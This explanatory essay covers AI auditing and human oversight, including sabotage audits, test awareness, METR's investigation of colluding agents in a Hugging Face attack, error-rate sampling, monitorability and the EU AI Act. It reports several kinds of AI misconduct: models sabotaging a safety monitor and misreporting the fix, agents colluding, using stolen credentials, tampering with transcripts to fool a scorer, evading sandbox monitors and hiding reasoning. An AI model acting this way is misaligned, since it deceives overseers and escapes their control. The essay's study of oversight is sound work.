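Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable investigator would probably do better. But ten guesses is generous. An auditor who gives the pharmacy ten suspicions, one of them correct, leaves it with nine false leads to follow up. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, because narrow training tends to leave clear traces inside a model.

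### Three saboteurs among five models

Anthropic uses AI auditors before it releases a model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of that procedure in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones for comparison. They did not train the saboteurs to hide the sabotage.

An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Sam Bowman, who does this job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs. He got all five right and was more than 97% confident about the saboteurs. Coin flips would get all five right one time in 32.

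On its own, the agent identified only one of the three. In one transcript, a user asked that model to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model stopped the crashes by removing everything the monitor was looking for, then reported that the service was fixed.

The agent had evidence against the other two as well. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage, but its overall summary left this out, and the models' average scores looked no worse than those of the harmless ones. Averages can easily hide a few terrible transcripts. Suppose 990 transcripts score 0.2 for general oddness and ten score 1 for blatant sabotage:

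(990 × 0.2 + 10 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.208

Without the sabotage, the average would have been 0.2. Nobody would notice the difference, but anyone who read the ten highest-scoring transcripts would see the sabotage at once. Bowman found most of his evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

Telling an auditing agent to report its ten worst transcripts might help, but someone would still have to decide what the transcripts mean. For example, one of the harmless models gave a clearly false report when acting as a monitor. Bowman looked for other clear examples of sabotage by that model, found none, and left the estimated probability that it was a saboteur below 50%.

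Treutlein and colleagues point out that all five models behaved more erratically than the Claude models Anthropic releases. The saboteurs' scores would have stood out against a released model's, and the agent would have succeeded alone. But a much subtler saboteur could make only errors that looked like honest mistakes. No single transcript would then reveal the sabotage, and an auditor would have to compare the model's error rates over many tasks. Anthropic had not seen its auditing agents do that effectively.

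### Models that recognise a test

Capable models can often detect tests, and they may behave better when they do. For example, the pharmacy's chatbot might detect a test if a customer says, unprompted, that no manager will ever read the conversation.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a model that checks each of the auditor's moves and has the auditor rewrite any that seem implausible. Anthropic also made the old seeds more realistic and wrote 70 new ones. Together, the checker and the revised seeds produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models remarked that they were in a test. How often models suspect a test without writing it down is unknown.

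Making the scenarios more realistic also made the scores harder to interpret. The revised versions placed opportunities to misbehave later in the conversation and surrounded them with ordinary material, and some models missed them. Someone therefore has to read the transcripts to find out whether a model with a good score behaved well or never noticed the opportunity.

The next version is meant to avoid invented surroundings altogether. An add-on called Dish runs the model inside the software it would run in when deployed. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* explains that the model sees its real instructions and tools, while the auditor talks to it as a user would. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* found that combining Dish with repeated criticism of the auditor's drafts tripled Petri's score on a measure of realism.

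Another weakness is that Petri normally invents new details for each run. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* notes that this makes two runs of the same scenario hard to compare. If the pharmacy's chatbot recommends a doctor in one run and a syrup in the next, the reason may just be that Petri gave the pharmacy more syrups in the second run.

Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri* reports that the company has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and that the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep the tool independent of any AI developer. That makes it more credible, but a developer that runs Petri on its own models still chooses the seed instructions and decides which transcripts to follow up on.

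### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

After an incident, investigators have to reconstruct what agents did and why. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently with the main aim of learning how an automated scorer would grade their work.

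Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, trying to understand the agents' behaviour. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including what the agents had done, what their reasoning was, and whether they had tried to conceal anything. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

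OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, estimates that the transcripts alone were as long as 10,000 novels. At eight hours a novel, one person would need about 40 years of full-time work to read the transcripts.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents, which often directed other agents, looked for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for people to inspect. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in API credits and raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (pieces of text) a minute. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, asked for more data, and checked what they could.

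The requests for data made a big difference. For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. However well the analysts read those, they couldn't have learned much about agents outside the selection. After the investigators pointed out the gap, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which the investigators already had.

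To test whether the new set was complete, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board.

### Why the analysts were hard to check

The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which METR reports were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The agents' messages and reasoning also made little sense out of context, so checking one sentence of an analyst's report could mean reading a lot of the transcript behind it. The investigators had to take much of the analysis on trust.

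Some of the analysts' work was wrong. One analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another made up differences between two datasets. The investigators did not notice these and other errors for some time, and they expect there are more they never caught.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with an innocent description. The analyst didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had received approval from "the board", which was the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

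This could happen to an analyst built on any model. An agent's transcript consists largely of its reasons for what it did, and an analyst that reads millions of words of this may start to find those reasons convincing. Something similar may have happened to Anthropic's monitor, which flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning.

### A model investigating its own kind

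The analysts were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5% of the agents in the attack. The rest of the attacking agents were an unreleased research model. METR could not rule out that Sol lied in some of its analysis. The same model had just cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was forbidden, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more inclined to do the same. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have.

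Caution about relying on AI agents to audit other AI systems seems reasonable. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which leading models from several developers misbehaved, including by falsifying the labels used to monitor other AI systems.

Sol could be a poor investigator of itself even if it were honest. A model that tends to find a shortcut acceptable while doing a task may well find it acceptable when reading about another copy taking it. A second copy is then a weak check on the first, as in the case of the stolen credentials. A model from another company might help, but models from different companies also share many mistakes.

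The investigators also had to consider whether the transcripts were accurate, because agents had altered the record of their own actions in about 7% of them. The alterations they found were all small tests and easy to spot, but more ambitious ones might have been harder to detect.

In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated reason for tampering was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, though OpenAI seems never to have set up such a check. Just expecting an AI overseer was enough to make some agents try to deceive it, so investigators should compare transcripts with records the agents could not have changed.

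### Would people have done better?

METR concluded that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors and written much more useful reports. But it also concluded that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

The first conclusion is a judgment by people who saw the errors, and no human team analysed any of the same transcripts to test it. It is still plausible, because a careful person probably wouldn't invent differences between datasets or accept the attackers' approval of one another as an excuse. But it depends on people having "enough time", and after months of reading, a person might also get bored and miss things. Better instructions improved the analysts somewhat, so part of the difference may be fixable.

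The second conclusion is hard to dispute. If Albergotti's estimate is right, the average transcript was as long as seven or eight novels and would take about 60 hours to read. Three people working ten-hour days for six days could have read only three of the 1,300 transcripts.

But the investigation could have lasted longer than six days. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR itself thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. In about 15 weeks, three people could read 30 randomly chosen transcripts in full. That would be only 2% of the total, but it would let them measure how often the analysts had misdescribed a transcript or omitted something important.

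Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", after "slop", a common word for low-quality AI output. Albergotti concludes that countering AI with AI "came up short" in a real-world test. That is fair if the test was whether people could rely on the analysts, but the investigators would have known much less about what happened without them.

Some findings also deserve more trust than others. The investigators could check the coverage of their transcripts with a random sample and their reconstructed times against 20 exact ones from OpenAI. They had no such check on the analysts' accounts of why agents acted as they did and how deceptive the agents were, and they warn that these accounts may be too charitable.

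### A better division of labour

AI analysts would be most useful for work that people can check quickly, such as searching, counting, and matching messages to the agents that wrote them. People should judge motive and deception themselves, and should read the relevant passages before reading an AI analyst's opinion of them.

Requiring a quotation and its location for every claim, much as Petri's judge has to collect quotations first, would make invented claims easier to catch, but it wouldn't reveal what an analyst had left out. To check for omissions, people could read a random sample of transcripts themselves or add transcripts containing known misbehaviour. If the analysts found 45 of 50 such cases, their detection rate on cases of that kind would probably be between 78% and 97%. Some of the agents in these added transcripts should have good excuses for misbehaving, because the real analysts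 did badly on such cases.

It would also be better to use analysts built on a model that had no part in the incident. That might have meant letting another company's model read OpenAI's raw chains of thought. OpenAI might have refused, since it let the investigators publish only 30 excerpts, to protect its intellectual property.

Finally, investigators need to be able to run experiments. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and search the training data for earlier examples. The August investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR suspects that the agents began looking for ways to cheat because many of their tasks were accidentally impossible. With access to the model, the investigators could have tested this by giving it solvable versions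 of the same tasks and seeing whether it still cheated.

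## What would justify giving people a smaller part?

People can safely do less once tests show that the AI overseer does as well without them on the cases it will face, provided someone is ready to take the work back if that stops being true. A few thousand spot checks that find no errors can be evidence that one version of a system has a low error rate on ordinary cases, but they are little evidence about the next version or about errors the checkers can't recognise. People can also end up doing less before anyone has such evidence, because they stop paying attention to an overseer that is nearly always right.

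### A handover in stages

The pharmacy chain could reduce its pharmacists' part in stages. They would start by judging every answer in a trial, separately from the AI judge. Next they would decide only selected cases. Some AI developers already use this arrangement for their own agents. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI monitors flag suspicious activity and human reviewers then judge the flagged activity. Later the pharmacists would check only random samples, and finally they would only write the rules and test the AI judge.

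| What people do | What justifies this stage | What should send the chain back a stage |
|---|---|---|
| Decide every case | Nothing, since the chain starts here | Does not apply |
| Decide selected cases | The judge does at least as well as pharmacists on the cases it keeps | Random checks find too many errors among those cases |
| Check random samples | Pharmacists no longer improve on the judge even where its confidence is low, and staff can undo a wrong verdict in time | A sample exceeds the error limit, or the chatbot, the judge or the kinds of question change |
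| Set rules and test the judge | Through several updates, tests have predicted the error rate that samples then found | A serious error turns up that the tests missed |

The chain should write down its error limits before the handover, because once it has moved the pharmacists to other work, everyone will have a reason to explain away a bad result.

Different questions can be at different stages. The chain can check a sample afterwards to estimate how many customers received bad advice, but this doesn't protect those customers. People should therefore keep deciding the cases where a mistake can't be undone, such as doses for infants.

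Going back a stage also requires people who can still do the work. A pharmacist who hasn't judged an answer for two years may be a poor replacement for a failing judge, so some pharmacists need to keep judging answers.

### Which cases to leave with people

At the selected-cases stage, the people running the chain need to know how much human work a given level of reliability takes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this and reports the result as a "deployment profile". The study tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and its confidence, and an oversight policy determined which verdicts went to a clinician.

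Their procedure uses one set of cases to find the cheapest policy that reaches a target reliability. The evaluators then test that policy, unchanged, on cases they haven't used. DeepMind's fact-checking study lacked this second step.

Two of the agents, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But for GPT-5.4 to qualify at a reliability of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of cases, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5.

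A difference like this can arise when one agent's confidence better predicts its mistakes. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 200 of 1,000 answers. The first judge makes 180 of its errors on the 300 answers it is least confident about. If pharmacists correct every error they review, they can raise accuracy to 98% by reviewing those 300. The second judge's confidence is unrelated to its errors, so the pharmacists would need to review about 900 answers to reach the same accuracy.

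A 76% target still leaves almost one case in four wrong, which few hospitals would accept, so the experiment mainly demonstrates the method. Chatrath and colleagues also work at Scale AI, which sells AI services to businesses. But their framework can usefully show when no available policy reaches the target. It also lets a company set a separate limit on severe failures, which a good average could otherwise hide.

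Saved records are enough to test a policy only when people review finished work. If a person steps in halfway through a task, the agent's later steps change, so evaluators have to run or simulate the task again.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the chain picks n of the judge's verdicts at random, and pharmacists check them and find no errors. If the judge's true error rate is p, the chance of a sample this clean is:

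(1 − p)ⁿ

When the error rate p is about 3 / n, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is about 5%. A clean sample therefore supports an error rate below 3 / n with 95% confidence. For 3,000 checks, that limit is 0.1%, because a judge that was wrong once in every 1,000 verdicts on average would get through all 3,000 without an error only about 5% of the time.

An error rate under 0.1% may be less reassuring than it sounds, because a judge that gives two million verdicts a year could still get up to 2,000 of them wrong. The 3,000 checks take 250 hours at five minutes each. Supporting a limit of 0.001% would take 300,000 checks and 25,000 hours, so sampling is a poor way to rule out rare disasters.

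Finding a single error raises the limit from 3 / n to about 4.7 / n. With one error in 3,000 checks, the chain could claim only "under 0.16%". To claim "under 0.1%", it would need about 4,700 checks with only one error. Even a judge with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, would make at least one mistake in 3,000 checks 78% of the time. The chain should therefore plan for a larger sample from the start rather than add checks until the figure looks good, which would make a bad judge more likely to pass.

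A low error rate also doesn't show that the judge catches dangerous answers, because if they are rare, a judge that approves everything is rarely wrong. The detection rate has to be measured separately, with planted dangerous answers.

### How a clean sample can mislead

The 3 / n rule applies only to the version of the system that the pharmacists checked. If the chain updates its chatbot every month, it needs 3,000 new checks a month to keep claiming "under 0.1%". That is 100 a day, or about eight hours of a pharmacist's time. Older checks still provide some evidence if the update was small, but nobody can calculate how much without testing the new version.

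The cases can also become harder while the system stays the same. Suppose 2,850 of the 3,000 clean checks were on simple questions and 150 were on complicated ones, about customers who take five or more medicines. For the complicated questions, the limit is 3 / 150, or 2%. If the chain then starts serving nursing homes and half its questions become complicated, the overall error rate could be about 1%, ten times the original limit. Checking more complicated questions at the start would have given a better estimate of their error rate.

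Deliberate attacks are an extreme kind of hard case. In a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one monitor's miss rate rose from under 1% to about 23% when the researchers optimised the attacks, according to a Vietnamese press report, Thanh Niên's *Các bài kiểm tra an toàn AI Agent*.

The rule also assumes that checkers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only a share r of them, the limit becomes:

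3 / (n × r)

In the study by Shi and colleagues, people were right on 36.7% of the items that Claude Sonnet got wrong, and on 20.6% after seeing its candidate answers. If the pharmacists recognised errors at those rates, 3,000 checks with no errors found would support only the claim that the error rate is under 0.27% or under 0.49%, respectively. The checks would never reveal mistakes that the pharmacists share with the judge.

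Finally, a model may behave better when it expects a check. OpenAI also reports this problem in its own tests, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), a press report in Russian. Random checks on real work are less vulnerable to this than tests. If the chain draws its sample only after the judge has given its verdicts, those verdicts can't depend on which ones the pharmacists will read.

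A deceptive judge might still wait until the checks end to misbehave. This is a good reason to keep checking a small random sample, even when people otherwise only set rules and run tests, and not to tell the judge how large the sample is.

### Stronger evidence

A company that samples an overseer's verdicts learns little about whether its people still understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues designed their comprehension audits to test this in AI research. An auditor chooses a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and calls the people responsible to a meeting at short notice, where they must explain the work without AI assistance. For each important part of the design, the code and the process behind it, at least one of them must have a thorough understanding. Good familiarity is enough for the findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain why a neural network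 behaves as it does, since the whole field has trouble with that.

If the group fails, the company has to pause every release that depends on the work until someone can explain that work. After repeated failures, a unit can lose its permission to release anything and be forced to withdraw earlier releases. The audit therefore includes the rule for reversing a handover. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for leading AI developers that makes human understanding a condition for continuing.

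The 17 random audits they suggest would catch widespread ignorance but not occasional gaps. By the same reasoning as the 3 / n rule, 17 clean audits would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 16%.

Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at a leading AI developer, and Bodkin and colleagues describe the grading criteria as immature. People might study the work just before the meeting, which is why they get short notice. They might also understand the work and still share a mistake with the AI that produced it. An audit can show that someone can oversee the work, but it doesn't measure how accurately they or the AI overseer judge it.

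Outside testers can look for failures that a company's own samples miss. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, began testing other companies' monitors with a pilot on Anthropic's auto mode, which allows or blocks a coding agent's next action. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) says the pilot was meant to build a method and establish good practice. The pilot is therefore a first step towards independent evidence, and a company couldn't use it to justify removing people.

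Apollo Research also wants outsiders to assess how a developer trained a model. They would examine earlier versions of the model, its behaviour during training, the rewards it received, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model won't be enough, because a model that schemes may have learned to hide it by then. The argument is plausible, but Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard.

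A safety case, which is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, could bring these kinds of evidence together. Its main advantage for a handover is that its assumptions are explicit. If the pharmacy's case depends on pharmacists recognising 90% of dangerous answers, and a test later shows that they recognise 60%, everyone can see that the argument has failed and that the pharmacists should get their old duties back.

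OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to public release. The reviews cover the model and its safeguards. An internal advisory group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This is useful discipline, but the company that wants to release the model still writes the safety case and judges whether it succeeds.

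A safety case that relies on AI monitors also needs good measurements of how well those monitors work. METR suggests using such measurements to decide how much and what kind of monitoring an agent needs. At present, these measurements would often be weak evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't yet understand their effectiveness and limits well.

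Bodkin and colleagues would keep human oversight of AI that helps to build its successors until a developer has a strong safety case for doing without it. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove people, which seems right where a mistake could spread into every later model. Requiring such a strong case is harder to justify for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, where a few hundred checks would be enough and an apology would make up for a mistake.

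### Evidence that goes out of date

The best argument for delegating more to AI is that existing oversight techniques largely work for today's systems. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* bases this conclusion on a literature review, AISI's own analysis, and 25 interviews with experts in companies, governments, nonprofits and universities.

The same work is also one of the strongest warnings against making a handover permanent. Taylor (2026) explains in *Loss of Oversight* that today's oversight depends on properties that AI systems happen to have, such as reasoning in text that people can read. AISI identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. For example, a future model might reason entirely in its internal activations or store its memories as numbers that nobody can interpret. Probes that read activations are already in use, but AISI doesn't think such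 methods are mature enough to replace what developers could lose.

The experts disagreed about how much this would matter. They disagreed partly over whether monitoring only an agent's actions, and blocking or undoing suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm. If so, a company could still use AI monitors after the agent's reasoning became unreadable; otherwise, it would need much better evidence that the agent itself was trustworthy. They also disagreed about whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave provide meaningful evidence, and many arguments for a handover would rely on such tests.

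AISI's December 2026 follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues), reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press article on the study, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified thoughts out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A monitor that relies on written reasoning may therefore capture less of a newer model's thinking.

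In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs:

0.36 × 0.45 = 16%

This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor nearly always caught escapes that required the most complicated actions. A newer model, which AISI did not name, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts, so the rate hasn't risen with every new model. But a company that had removed its human reviewers because of results from the earlier models would have had good reason to bring them back.

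AISI points out that many of the properties oversight depends on are not routinely tracked, so a company could miss some of the loss. For every new model, the company could rerun the tests that justified its handover, and agree in advance which results would mean returning cases to people.

### Losing people without deciding to

A company can leave every reviewer in place and still lose most of their attention. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two professors at the business school. They found that keeping reviewers attentive costs more as AI makes fewer errors. (Wharton used generative AI to help write the summary.)

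A simple example shows why. Suppose that checking an answer properly takes effort that a pharmacist values at $1, and that the chain pays a bonus whenever the final answer is right. A pharmacist who checks always earns the bonus. One who approves everything unread earns it whenever the AI was right. Checking is worth the effort only if:

bonus × AI's error rate ≥ $1

If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the bonus has to be at least $10 an answer. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time, the bonus has to be at least $1,000, because a pharmacist who reads nothing already earns it 99.9% of the time.

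Bastani and Cachon conclude that an organisation might sensibly rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, delay using it, or even choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. They would prefer an AI whose strengths and weaknesses are predictable, so that people know when to pay attention. That is a reason to give people selected cases rather than ask them to watch everything.

Planted errors could also lower the cost. If the chain plants errors in 5% of the answers in the queue, it can pay pharmacists $20 for each one they catch. This makes checking worth their effort, and the bonuses average about $1 an answer however rarely the AI itself is wrong. The pharmacists must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, and the chain has to remove any planted errors they miss before a customer sees them.

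Money is only part of the problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the design of today's AI agents makes careful oversight hard even for people who want to do it. Agents repeatedly ask for permission to continue, so users get into the habit of approving. They also produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can follow. Experienced programmers cope by treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or by assuming code is correct if it passes its tests.

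Skills fade as well. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues review studies suggesting that this is happening with AI. They also warn that, because companies often train models on human feedback, careless approvals could teach the next model that careless work is acceptable.

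Their paper argues from existing research and doesn't include a new experiment. They recommend moments that deliberately slow the user down, displays that help people follow what an agent is doing, training in recognising fatigue, and rotating people before they tire. These measures would slow the work that agents are supposed to speed up, so companies may be reluctant to adopt them.

Software development already shows some signs that human attention is being spread more thinly. In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, the typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the spring of 2026 than in early 2024. Over the same period, human comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier level on changes that showed signs of AI use and to 46% on other changes. Roughly speaking, reviewers were making a similar number of comments on nearly three times as much code,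 although the figures don't cover exactly the same changes.

According to Inc. Russia, the average OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of 2026. Someone who spent a whole working day reviewing that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it. Inc. Russia also reports that AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister in November, warning that errors missed when AI checks such work could affect the next generation of models.

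If the amount of AI work grows and the number of reviewers doesn't, people end up with a smaller part, even if none of these companies decided that they should. The pharmacy chain could detect this by recording what share of planted errors its pharmacists catch. If they catch 90% in January and 45% in June, the chain's human oversight has become half as effective, even though the same people are on duty.

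### What European law requires

For some uses of AI, a company cannot legally remove people entirely. Gaube and colleagues explain that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee "high-risk" AI systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards leave. This category includes AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, but would not normally include a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours.

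The people in charge must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the system's output, disregard or override it, and intervene. They must also stay alert to their own tendency to trust the system too much. Developers must design the system so that these people can understand what it can and cannot do, although Bodkin and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't clearly specify how much they must understand.

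The duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

These requirements cover what people must be able to do, and generally don't require a person to decide every case. A bank could probably let AI handle routine loan applications while people decided selected cases or checked samples, as long as those people could stop the system and overturn its decisions. A bank whose staff only wrote rules and ran tests would have more trouble showing that anyone could step in. The Act sets no error rate at which a company must give people a larger part again, so each company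 must choose its own limit and defend it.
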